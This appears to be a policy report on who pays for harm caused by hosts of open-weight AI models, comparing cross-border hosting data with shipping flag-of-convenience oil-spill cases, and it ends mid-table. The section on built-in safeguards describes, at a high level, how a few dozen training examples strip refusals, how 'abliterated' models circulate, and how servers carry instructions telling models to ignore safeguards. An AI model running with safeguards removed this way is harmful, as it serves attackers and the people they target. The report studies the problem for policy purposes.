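When a host has few assets, joint liability does more to compensate victims than to prevent harm. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser 2013) explains that it moves the risk of a defendant's insolvency from the victims to the defendants that can pay. If the host paid 500,000 euros of a 10 million euro liability, the other defendants would owe the remaining 9.5 million, but the host would still have only 500,000 to lose.

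The host's behaviour would change if a richer party could influence it. The data-centre owner in C could make customer checks a condition of the rental contract and cut off a host that ignored them. The developer in A has much less influence over the host, so proposals to make the developer liable have to work mainly by changing what it does before release.

Joint liability can also discourage a moderately rich party from taking care, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose the data-centre owner has 4 million euros and could cut the harm from 10 million to 5 million by disconnecting the host quickly. If it owed only a quarter of the harm, acting quickly would reduce its bill from 2.5 million to 1.25 million. Under joint liability, if the others were insolvent, it would owe the full amount and lose its 4 million either way. Neither joint liability nor liability for a share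 is therefore always better when some defendants have limited assets.

### What insurance and regulation would repair

A host with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If it had 500,000 euros, 95% of its premium for full cover would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer can see how careful the host is. A fair premium would then be 50,000 euros with care and 200,000 without, giving the host the same incentive to take care as a company that could pay the full 10 million.

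Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe that care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that careful and careless companies then pay the same premium. A fully insured host would lose nothing when harm occurred, so even its small incentive of 7,500 euros would disappear. Partial cover can also weaken the incentive, because the premium leaves the company with less to lose. If the host paid 100,000 euros for 5 million euros of cover, it would have 400,000 euros left, and care would save it 6,000 euros instead of 7,500.

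An insurer could check fairly easily whether a host has a procedure for identifying customers. Judging how well the host screens requests would be harder, especially if the insurer had to read customers' private text to do it.

Another option is to require hosts to hold a minimum level of assets. In the example, 4 million euros would be enough to make care worthwhile, even though the harm is 10 million. But the requirement would also exclude small hosts that would have been careful and useful.

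Insurance helps with cross-border claims only if somebody can make the host buy it and victims can claim against the insurer. An insurer with an office in E could pay claims there, much as the oil-spill conventions let victims claim against a shipowner's insurer. But insurance doesn't solve the problem of splitting liability four ways, because the host would insure only its own quarter of the liability, and taking care would lower its premium by just 37,500 euros.

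Direct regulation doesn't depend on what the host would owe in court. A regulator can require customer checks and screening as a condition of doing business, and stop hosts that don't comply. This works even if a host is too poor to pay damages or would owe only a quarter of them. But the regulator has to choose sensible precautions, and it needs some way to stop a foreign service. A fine is no better than a damages award if the host can't pay it or the regulator can't collect it.

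Even well-enforced regulation does not compensate victims, and it allows too many hosts to operate because they don't bear the full cost of the remaining harm. A host with 500,000 euros that followed the rules would face costs of 62,500 euros a year, including what it expected to pay victims. It would open if it could earn 80,000 euros a year, although the cost to society would be 110,000. Shavell suggests that a combination of policies is probably best, because each is imperfect.

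### Whether countries compete by lowering standards

If hosts choose where to register by comparing laws, governments may relax their rules to attract them, which critics call a race to the bottom. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) traces the debate to American company law, where critics complained as early as 1904 that states were loosening their rules to win registrations.

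In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued that this competition benefited managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied that it would produce better law, because a company registered under bad rules would find it harder to raise money and its share price would fall. Both expected competition to make rules laxer, and they disagreed only about whether laxer rules were worse. Swire therefore recommends treating these as two separate questions.

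*The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) defends competition between American states over pollution standards. It relies partly on a model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which states use taxes and environmental standards to attract investment. More investment raises residents' wages but also pollutes their air. Because the same people receive the wages and breathe the air, each state in the model chooses a standard that balances the two correctly.

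Revesz accepted that strategic behaviour by states could upset this result, but he thought it could make standards too strict as well as too lax. He also argued that a federal minimum standard for pollution control would not end the competition, because states would compete through taxes or other rules instead.

However, Revesz makes an exception for harm that crosses borders, which he considers a compelling reason for central rules if the states involved are unlikely to reach a bargain. His evidence includes tall chimneys, which helped states meet federal limits on local air pollution by sending the pollution to neighbouring states. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

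Like a state whose tall chimneys send pollution to its neighbors, Country B can collect taxes and fees from the host while the break-ins happen in E. Its government may have little reason to pay for inspections that mainly protect foreigners, whether or not it is competing with other countries. Swire adds that the case for competition assumes officials can measure costs and benefits accurately. For AI hosting, they would need to know whether the chance of serious harm is closer to 2% or 0.2%.

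Evidence from other fields suggests that full regulatory races are uncommon. A race requires companies to move because of differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules with those moves in mind. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, political pressures within each place lead to different rules.

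In *The Race to the Middle*, Magnuson expects American states to converge on mainstream rules instead. Companies like familiar and compatible rules, and states that adopt them run less risk of federal intervention. No world government can intervene in B, but a country that wants to attract large hosts might still copy rules those companies already know.

A general collapse of standards therefore seems unlikely, but hosts can still escape strict rules if a few countries have weak ones, for whatever reason, and hosts can serve customers everywhere from those countries.

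### Why some hosts may take care without liability

A host may also take care because it would lose business after a serious incident. In the example, care is worthwhile even without liability if the incident would cost the host at least 4 million euros in future profits. A company as large as Fireworks may well stand to lose that much, but a new host with rented computers and few regular customers probably doesn't.

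Shavell finds that this argument is strongest when a company's own customers suffer the harm. Customers who know about the risk will pay more for a safer product, so the company has a reason to improve it. Requiring such companies to hold assets or insurance can then do more harm than good. A bank that buys access to a model for its own staff, for example, can ask how the host tests and monitors it, and switch hosts if the answers are poor.

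The argument from reputation is weaker when the harm falls on strangers. In a break-in, the host's customer is the criminal, not the victim, and the criminal may prefer a host that doesn't vet its customers. Those whom reputable hosts turn away can go to a careless one. Most users could therefore be on well-run services while most of the danger comes from a few small hosts. Routers can further weaken the effect of reputation by hiding the host's identity from users.

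### Three predictions

If liability theory describes the market correctly, evidence from AI hosting and from older cross-border industries should show the following:

1. The responsible party is hard to identify. A careless company that nobody can trace pays nothing, so it gains from using shell companies or intermediaries. It would count against this prediction if the hosts of the riskiest models openly gave their names and addresses.
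2. Victims who identify the responsible party cannot reach it or collect from it. Companies can choose how much money to keep in the business that carries the risk, and they can move the rest elsewhere. The signs would be thinly funded companies, missing insurance and unpaid judgments.
3. Activity moves to lenient places after other places tighten their rules. A host that had to take care and insure itself fully in E would face costs of 110,000 euros a year, compared with 10,000 for a careless host in B with 500,000 euros in assets. It would gain by moving if the lost customers and other costs of the move came to less than 100,000 euros a year. To confirm this, researchers would need to see hosts or customers move after a rule changed, because a lenient country may have many hosts for other reasons, such as cheap electricity.

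## Measurements of where open-weight models run and which safeguards remain

Nobody has counted all the companies that host open-weight models. Router companies see the traffic they forward, repositories count downloads, and security researchers scan the internet for publicly accessible servers. These sources are fairly good evidence of how much people use open-weight models and which companies sell access to them, but much weaker evidence of where the machines are or whether hosts chose a country for its laws.

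### How much traffic goes to open-weight models

The largest published study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, which routes requests to more than 60 hosts. It concentrates on the year to November 2025. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had access to details such as the model, the host and the number of tokens, but not to the text of requests. Open-weight models grew to about a third of the traffic by late 2025. The weekly share of Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some later weeks. The study located customers by billing address but did not break traffic down by the host's country.

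*In-Region Routing*, an OpenRouter product announcement by Moberg, reports that between September 2025 and August 2026 the open-weight share rose from 26% to 60% for requests from the United States and from 16% to 65% for requests from the EU. Most of this open-weight traffic goes to Chinese models.

Vercel, which runs a competing router, reports a lower figure. According to its guide *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs*, open-weight models handled 36% of the tokens on its gateway in July 2026, up from 11% in April. They accounted for only 8.6% of customers' spending because their tokens cost about a seventh as much as those of the leading closed models. The guide promotes the gateway, and outsiders cannot check its numbers.

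None of these figures is a share of the world market. People who use a router want to switch between models, so they probably try cheap open-weight models more often than a company under contract to one developer. Most of the traffic at large hosts also doesn't pass through routers. OpenRouter's directory shows about 10 billion tokens a day going to Fireworks, which reportedly processes more than 40 trillion a day in total, so OpenRouter would account for about 1/4,000 of that host's traffic.

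AI Ping, a Chinese router, serves a different group of customers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a sample of its requests from the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 hosts the router listed, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Demand was much more concentrated than supply, with the top five of the 16 model groups shown taking 87.4% of the requests. Several hosts offered QwQ-32B although few customers used it, so the number of hosts offering a model is a poor guide to its use. The team works for AI Ping and withheld the absolute request volumes to protect customers.

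Download counts are even harder to interpret. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. But a host can serve millions of customers from one download, while automated software may fetch the same files repeatedly. The counts also combine very different models. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some that were about 400 times larger than others.

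### Where commercial hosts are

The best public evidence on hosts' countries is OpenRouter's *Providers*, a directory that gives a monthly token count for each of 67 companies and a country label for most of them. The table totals those counts from around the beginning of May 2026. Since the directory includes closed models, the last column counts only companies that mainly run other developers' models. It leaves out developers' own services and large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, which sell both open-weight and closed models.

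| Country label | Share of all tokens | Share among companies that mainly run others' models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% | 89% |
| Singapore | 24% | 6% |
| China | 13% | 0% |
| EU countries | 1% | 4% |
| Other or no label | 5% | 1% |

Commercial hosting on this router is therefore quite concentrated. Three companies, NovitaAI, DeepInfra and AtlasCloud, handled about 60% of the tokens in the last column, and all three are labelled American. A host like the one in country B would be unusual.

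Singapore's large share is misleading. Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot account for 96% of it, and LLM Gateway's *AI provider information*, a catalogue of 45 services dated August 29, 2026, lists all four as headquartered in China. If the table assigned tokens by headquarters, China's share of all tokens would be about 36% instead of 13%.

A label also doesn't show where the computers are. LLM Gateway buys access to Alibaba Cloud from an American company, Alibaba Cloud US LLC. Alibaba has its headquarters in China, and requests go to machines in Singapore unless the customer chooses another region. A regulator could reasonably call the service American, Chinese or Singaporean.

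Nobody appears to have published a count of where commercial hosts run their machines. The LLM Gateway catalogue doesn't specify a processing region for 41 of the 45 services. Some hosts advertise a location, usually to attract customers who care about privacy. The European router EUrouter lists Berget AI, which runs open-weight models on its own machines in Stockholm, and GreenPT, a Dutch company whose service runs in France. Moberg reports that Baseten, Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure serve Chinese models from American data centres, and that the French developer Mistral serves Z.ai's GLM 5.2 from the EU.

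The location of AI chips sets some limits on where large hosts can be. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found only 30 countries with public cloud centres containing the graphics processors that large models need. It also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the computing power of large AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. Those clusters train models as well as run them, so hosting could be more spread out. But a host of the largest models couldn't set up in just any small country with lenient laws unless it rented machines elsewhere.

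### Servers that anyone on the internet can use

Security researchers have directly measured where internet-exposed computers running Ollama are located. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing a single setting or using a common installation method can open it to the whole internet, and it has no built-in password.

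SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day scan, run jointly with the internet-mapping company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), China had a little over 30% of them, and the other leading locations were the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Of all the servers, 36% were seen only once, and 13% accounted for about three quarters of all sightings.

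A longer academic study, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar distribution. The researchers contacted every public IPv4 address on Ollama's usual port each day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 open addresses in total, and the number open on a given day rose from 10,473 to 16,059. When addresses are weighted by the number of days they stayed open, China had 29.1%, the United States 21.7%, Germany 9.1%, France 7.4% and Hong Kong 2.8%. The scan missed servers behind firewalls or on other ports. It also counted addresses rather than machines, so a server that changed its address would be counted twice.

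The ranking of host countries depends on what researchers count. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found that 35% of 320,012 exposed language-model services were in the United States and 18% were in China.

Few of these servers are likely to be hosts in the sense used here, because a company that sells access would want to stop strangers from using its models for free. Most also run small models. In the SentinelLABS scan, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, a fraction of a percent of Kimi K3's size. The scans mainly cover small models that people run carelessly, so they don't show where companies sell access to the strongest ones.

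Open servers still matter for safety, because a criminal can send requests to somebody else's machine without opening an account or paying. Nearly half of the servers SentinelLABS found could also let the model use other software. Owners seldom update open servers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, at most 2.9% of the addresses running versions with known security flaws had the relevant fix installed by the end of the study.

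### Whether the same weights behave alike at different hosts

A developer's safety tests apply to the service a customer receives only if the host runs the model the way the developer tested it, and hosts often run it differently. They may store the weights less precisely to save memory, use different software or limit the length of answers.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of six open-weight models. The researchers sent the same questions through a router, fixed each request to one host, and repeated the tests 13 and 43 days later. Every host scored 100% on simple classification questions. On multi-step mathematics problems, scores for Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% across eleven hosts. These first tests were short, so the percentages are rough, but larger tests also found a host of this model that scored almost normally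 on general knowledge and very badly on reasoning.

Paying more did not help customers avoid the bad hosts. More expensive hosts were usually faster, but the median correlation between price and accuracy was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Quality also changed without notice at some hosts during the study, so a customer or regulator who tested a host once could not assume the result would still hold six weeks later.

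The study by He and colleagues measured correct answers, not refusals of dangerous requests. Li and colleagues compared prices, speed and technical compatibility. There appears to be no published study of whether the same model refuses the same requests at different hosts, which is the comparison that matters most for safety. The accuracy results give some reason to doubt that it does, since a change that damages reasoning could also damage refusals, but nobody has shown that this happens in commercial services.

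Li and colleagues describe a method for checking which model a host is running, called Model Equality Testing. The tester collects many answers from the host and many from a trusted copy of the model, then tests statistically whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. This could expose a host that had secretly altered the weights, though it would not reveal what filters the host applied to other customers.

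### What hosts filter and record

Vercel warns customers that they lose the filtering included with closed models when they switch to an open-weight model, and that its own gateway has no built-in replacement. The application's developer has to add a filter. That works for the travel agency's chat window, but a criminal who buys access directly has no reason to add one.

The public directories give little information about the safeguards hosts apply themselves. OpenRouter's directory labels five of its 67 companies "Moderation required": Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenInference. Other hosts may filter requests without announcing it, and the label doesn't show how well the moderation works.

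There is better information about whether hosts log prompts. The LLM Gateway catalogue lists 25 of the 45 services as not logging them, including Moonshot, Together, Fireworks, DeepInfra and NovitaAI. Another 13 do log prompts, and seven haven't published an answer. These figures are based on LLM Gateway's understanding of the hosts' stated policies, and nobody has audited them.

Customers have good reasons to want a host that doesn't keep their text, and a hospital or law firm may refuse to use one that does. But a host without records can't easily check a customer's past requests for misuse, and people harmed by a model may find that the evidence no longer exists. Privacy and safety rules could therefore place conflicting demands on hosts.

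Hosts may also be unable to tell a router's customers apart. LLM Gateway passes on a "safety identifier", presumably a code for the individual user, to only five services: OpenAI, Anthropic and three run by Microsoft or Google. A host without this code can block a request when it detects an attempted break-in, but it may need the router's help to identify who sent it.

No one seems to have systematically compared what hosts forbid in their terms of use, or how often they close accounts. A host's written policy would be weak evidence of its practices anyway, because a careless host can easily copy a careful one's terms.

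### How long built-in safeguards last

If the host adds no filter, the only remaining protection is what the developer trained into the model. That protection works against casual users who accept a refusal, but does little against someone who can retrain the model. Gomes cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes, which is far too little retraining to meet the EU's one-third test for modifiers.

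Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only try to make this harder. The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. This has worked fairly well for whole fields of science, such as biology relevant to weapons, but not for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Results also vary with the method, and one team found that filtering made little difference in gpt-oss.

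Moonshot relied partly on this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is unclear how well it works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Restoring the lost ability requires suitable data and computing power, which makes it harder than removing a refusal, though how much harder is not yet known.

Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of versions on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Many are labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". They make up a small share of the repository, which according to Gomes held more than two million models by 2025, so even 10,000 altered versions would be less than half a percent of the total.

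A small share of models can still cause much of a particular harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, nobody has measured how many requests go to altered versions. SentinelLABS found at least 201 open servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That count is a minimum because the scan could read only some servers' instructions, and it doesn't include servers running altered weights. Commercial hosts are even harder to check because the company in B could change the weights without uploading them.

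### Whether victims could identify and reach a host

The large commercial hosts can be identified, contrary to liability theory's prediction that careless hosts would be hard to identify. The LLM Gateway catalogue gives the legal name of the company behind all 45 services, although the name may be unfamiliar. Customers of Moonshot may be dealing with Novascent Private Limited, and those of MiniMax with Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. One service, Gonka24, belongs to a company in Kazakhstan that hasn't published whether it logs prompts. But a host that wanted to hide probably wouldn't apply to be listed in a public catalogue, so these directories can't show how many hidden hosts exist.

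Open servers are harder to trace. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of them, depending on the method, and calls nearly a fifth of this infrastructure anonymous. That probably overstates the problem for an authority with legal powers, because Xu and colleagues matched more than 99% of addresses to a network, and the network's operator can often identify the customer using an address. Ten cloud companies accounted for 46.7% of the sightings in that study, so a regulator could reach many of the owners through a few large firms.

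The names of hosts may be of little use to the victim of a criminal network break-in, because the attack does not normally reveal which model wrote the program, let alone which host ran the model. To find out, the victim would need the attacker's computer or the host's records, and more than half of the catalogued services say they keep no prompts. The prediction about identification therefore looks stronger for tracing a particular harm to a host than for identifying hosts in general.

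The prediction about collecting compensation is largely untested. There appear to be no public figures on hosts' assets or insurance, or on court judgments that hosts have left unpaid. The catalogue does show that the company in the contract can differ from the well-known group behind it. A subsidiary's name doesn't show whether it holds plenty of money or almost none.

A regulator might have more success with the data-centre owner. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, based on public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by investment value. If the owner in C belonged to an American group, the United States might be able to give it orders even though the machines were abroad.

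This evidence suggests that a host can move to a third country and still depend on a company that a larger country can regulate. But the evidence has large gaps. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, and many of the centres may never run AI models. The power to give orders also wouldn't guarantee compensation for anyone in E.

### Whether hosts have moved to escape rules

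Open-weight hosting spreads quickly after a release. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in 2025 that use of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models on third-party hosts had grown nearly 20-fold since R1 came out. DeepSeek's own share of the traffic fell every month. But hosting can spread because anyone may copy the weights and compete on price or speed. It counts as displacement only if companies left because a rule had changed.

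The rise of open-weight models in Europe fails that test. In the year after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, their share of EU requests grew by 49 percentage points, while their share of US requests grew by 34 points without a comparable federal law. Lower prices and better models could explain much of both increases. Moberg's figures also show which models customers used, but not where those models ran, and they begin in September 2025, a month after the duties started.

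The jump in open-weight spending on Vercel's gateway between April and July 2026 has a similar problem, because the period includes June 12, when Anthropic had to switch off two closed models. Some customers may then have looked for a replacement that nobody could withdraw. But Vercel attributes the whole increase to two new models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which were good enough for work that customers used to give to closed models.

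Some customers are moving towards countries with stricter rules. OpenRouter sells businesses a guarantee that their requests will stay in the United States or Europe, and uses it to promote Chinese models to companies that would not send data to China. It hasn't published how many customers pay for the guarantee. Most independent hosts' traffic is labelled American, which also suggests that access to chips, capital and customers currently outweighs any advantage of operating in a lenient country.

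The Singaporean companies used by Chinese developers are the closest thing in these data to a flag of convenience. They might help a developer avoid Chinese or foreign rules, but they might also make it easier to take international payments or reassure customers. The directories list each company's position on a single date, so they don't show when it set up in Singapore or what had changed just before.

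Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would push users towards foreign hosts and unsupervised machines. As evidence, Gomes mostly cites other kinds of evasion, such as a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and employees who use AI tools their companies have banned. These cases make such a shift plausible, but none involves a host that relocated.

The lack of observed relocation is only weak evidence that hosts would stay where they are under stricter rules. Current AI laws place almost no safety duties on hosts, so they have had little reason to move.

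## Ship registers and accident claims: who pays under a flag of convenience

For about a century, shipowners have been able to choose which country regulates them, so shipping has a long record of accidents and lawsuits that AI hosting lacks. A merchant ship takes the nationality of the country that registers it, called the flag state. That country's rules on safety, crew and tax apply to the ship wherever it sails. An open register accepts ships whose owners have little real connection with the country, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience.

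### How an owner registers a ship abroad

Suppose a family in Greece buys a tanker and wants to sail it under the Liberian flag. The family sets up a company that owns only the tanker, and the company applies to the Liberian register. A classification society, a private organisation that checks ships against technical standards, surveys the tanker and often issues safety certificates on Liberia's behalf. The register then records the company as the owner. A management firm in Greece hires the crew, and an oil company may charter the ship to carry a cargo.

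A family with twenty tankers may have twenty such companies. Creditors of one company normally can't seize the ships of the other nineteen. If a company's ship sinks, the company has little left except an insurance policy, so it is judgment-proof. The arrangement is legal, and banks like it because debts from one ship don't threaten their mortgage on another.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. It doesn't define the link. It also requires the flag state to control its ships effectively, which includes having them surveyed, making sure crews are qualified and investigating serious accidents.

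In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled, in the case of the tanker Saiga, that the genuine link exists to make flag states carry out these duties, and that other countries cannot use its absence to challenge a registration. A country that thinks a flag state is neglecting a ship can report this to the flag state, which must investigate, but the ship keeps its flag. In April 2026 a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved guidelines on registration. The IMO acknowledged, in an announcement carried by the Association of Reintegration of Crimea, that no binding international framework governs how countries register ships.

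Even so, the law of the sea requires flag states to inspect their ships and investigate serious accidents. No treaty gives country B a comparably specific duty to inspect the hosts registered there or to investigate when one of them causes harm.

### Large open registers and small ones

Most of the world's shipping now sails under open flags, and the ten largest open registers hold 55% of it, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) gives Liberia 17.4% of world tonnage, Panama 15.2% and the Marshall Islands 12.5%, the shares that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published for January 1, 2025. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* shows the same three registers in the lead at the start of 2026. Greek owners have the world's largest fleet, but ISL counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

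The large open registers score well on safety. Every year the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on 19 criteria, such as their ships' port inspection results and which safety treaties they have joined. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan.

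The Chamber's members use these flags, so it isn't a neutral judge. Port authorities rate Panama a little lower. Lloyd's List reports that Panama is on the middle, "grey" list of the agreement between European and North Atlantic ports, but on the top, "white" list of the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific. The bottom of the European ranking has for years consisted mostly of smaller registers, such as those of Togo and the Comoros.

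None of these rankings adjusts for the age or type of the ships, so they don't show how much difference the flag itself makes. Suppose ports detain 1% of young ships and 6% of old ones, whatever flag they fly. A register with 90% young ships would have a detention rate of 1.5%, and one with 30% would have a rate of 4.5%. The second would look three times as bad even if both supervised their ships equally well. To measure the effect of supervision, a study would have to compare ships of the same age and type under different flags.

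The unadjusted figures are still useful to a country where ships call, because it cares how dangerous the arriving ships are, whatever the cause. Registers also choose whether to accept old ships. Panama recently introduced age limits and removed ships that were evading sanctions, and Lloyd's List links these steps to a 1.9% fall in Panama's fleet size.

Registers probably differ because a large one earns fees from thousands of reputable owners, who would leave if ports began stopping their ships more often. A register with few such customers has less to lose. If AI hosting developed the same way, a country with many large hosts would probably supervise them fairly well, and careless hosts would gather in countries with few others. A rule that treated all foreign hosts alike would then burden many careful companies to catch a few careless ones.

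### How the oil-spill conventions divide the bill

Countries that suffer from oil spills have joined treaties that set out in advance who pays and in what order, rather than relying on flag states to make owners pay.

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention provides the first layer of compensation. It makes the shipowner strictly liable for pollution, requires liability insurance and normally caps the owner's liability based on the ship's tonnage (IOPC Funds, *1992 Fund Financial Review 2023*, 2024). It also directs claims to the registered owner, so victims cannot sue the crew, manager, charterer or anyone who performs services for the ship unless that party caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

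Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must be insured and have a certificate on board. Member countries must make sure that every such tanker using their ports is insured, even if its flag state hasn't joined the convention. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot refuse to pay just because the owner is bankrupt.

If the first layer isn't enough, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay. The 1992 Fund forms the second layer, and IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026) describes a third, the Supplementary Fund, which countries can choose to join for additional cover. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country, whether or not they have ever used the ship involved in the accident.

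Channelling liability to the shipowner solves the problem of liability split four ways, because victims know whom to claim from and one policy covers the whole first layer. But it gives those who influence the ship's safety without owning it, such as the charterer that picks it, less reason to be careful. The cap on the owner's liability also depends on the size of the ship rather than the damage.

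The system can handle many small claims. After the tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in 2023, the Fund and the owner's insurer opened a joint claims office. By November 2025 it had registered 40,807 claims, mostly from the fishing industry, and paid 34,063 of them, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. But the Princess Empress was a Philippine ship in Philippine waters. The Erika and the Prestige, two foreign-flagged tankers that polluted Europe's Atlantic coast, tested the system much harder.

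### The Erika: a rich charterer in the victims' own country

The Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker chartered by the French oil company Total, broke up off Brittany on December 12, 1999. The spill polluted 400 kilometres of coastline.

IOPC Funds (2011) counted 7,131 claims totalling 388.9 million euros, on which the convention system had paid 129.7 million. The owner's insurer had paid 12.8 million of this, the limit of the owner's liability, and the Fund the other 116.9 million. Together they could not have paid more than 184.8 million (IOPC Funds, 2015).

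French prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and in France victims can claim compensation as part of a criminal trial. The defendants included Total; the ship's registered owner, Tevere Shipping; its manager, Panship; and RINA, the Italian classification society that had certified it (IOPC Funds, 2019). In 2008 the trial court found against Total, RINA and the men behind the owner and the manager, and ordered them to compensate the victims jointly.

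In March 2010 the Paris appeal court upheld the convictions and put the damage at 203.8 million euros: 165.4 million for material loss, 34.1 million for moral damage and 4.3 million for harm to nature itself. But it decided that channelling protected Total, as the charterer, from paying compensation. On September 25, 2012, France's highest court reversed that part of the judgment and made Total jointly liable with the others. The convention's protection doesn't cover recklessness, and the court found that Total and RINA had been reckless. IOPC Funds (2013) summarises both rulings.

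By then the question made little practical difference to the victims. *More Than a Decade Later, Total Loses Battle Over MV Erika Oil* (Smith, 2012) reports that Total had already paid 171 million euros after the 2008 verdict and spent another 200 million on the clean-up. Total didn't try to get the damages back when the appeal court ruled in its favour. ITIC (2024), an insurer of maritime professionals, says RINA paid 35.8 million. In October 2011 the Fund, the owner's insurer, RINA and Total had also settled the claims among themselves so that the victims would be paid as soon as possible (IOPC Funds, 2011).

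Total paid 371 million euros, nearly three times what the convention system had paid by 2011. The company was rich, based in the country where the harm happened and well known to the public there. The convention normally protects a party in Total's position, so a victim who relied on the convention alone would have had no claim against the largest payer.

### The Prestige: a large award and no one to collect it from

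The Prestige, sailing under the Bahamian flag, got into difficulty off north-western Spain on November 13, 2002, and sank six days later. It spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which reached Spain, France and Portugal. IOPC Funds (2022) reports that the ship's insurer, the London P&I Club, paid 22.8 million euros, the limit of the owner's liability, and that the Fund paid 147.9 million.

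Spain's Supreme Court ruled in January 2016 that the shipowner could not limit its liability and that the insurer was liable for up to 1 billion dollars. In December 2018 it quantified the losses, which came to 1,439 million euros after small corrections. The total included 554 million for environmental and moral damage, which the Fund doesn't cover. The 170.7 million from the convention system equalled about 12% of the award.

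Unlimited liability didn't help the claimants much, because the owner was Mare Shipping Inc, according to Comité Maritime International, and its ship had sunk in the Atlantic. The claimants turned to the insurer, and in March 2019 a Spanish court gave them a judgment against it for 855 million euros.

The London insurer's policy contained two clauses that decided the case. One required all disputes to be arbitrated in London. Under the other, known as "pay to be paid", the insurer owed nothing until the owner had paid the victims in full out of its own money. If an owner cannot pay, the insurer owes nothing under such a clause. In 2013 a London arbitrator had found that both clauses bound Spain. In *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal refused to register the Spanish judgment because it contradicted that award.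 Spain tried to appeal again, but in May 2025 the UK Supreme Court found that it had no jurisdiction to hear the case, according to the court's page for *The Kingdom of Spain (Appellant) v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance*.

On October 28, 2026, almost 24 years after the spill, the same court backed the insurer's separate attempt to recover damages from Spain and France for suing in Spain instead of going to arbitration (Law360, *Top UK Court Revives Insurer's Damages Bid In Oil Spill Dispute*). Spain may now have to pay the insurer an amount still to be decided (González, 2026, *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige*).

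The insurer paid the first 22.8 million euros despite the "pay to be paid" clause, because the convention gives victims a direct claim for that amount. For anything above that, victims depended on a private contract that the owner and the insurer had written for their own purposes. A law requiring hosts to carry insurance would therefore also have to specify which defences the insurer may use against victims.

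Spain, France and the Fund also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that had passed the Prestige as fit to sail. Spain sued in New York and lost in 2012 because it could not show recklessness. France sued in Bordeaux in 2010, and the society claimed to share the Bahamas' sovereign immunity. France's highest court rejected this defence in 2019, reasoning that a society can share a state's immunity when it certifies ships on that state's behalf, but not when it classifies them as a private service. The Fund's own claim was still open in 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. If country B let a private auditor certify its hosts, the auditor might claim the same immunity when victims sued it.

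| | Erika | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Year and flag | 1999, Malta | 2002, Bahamas |
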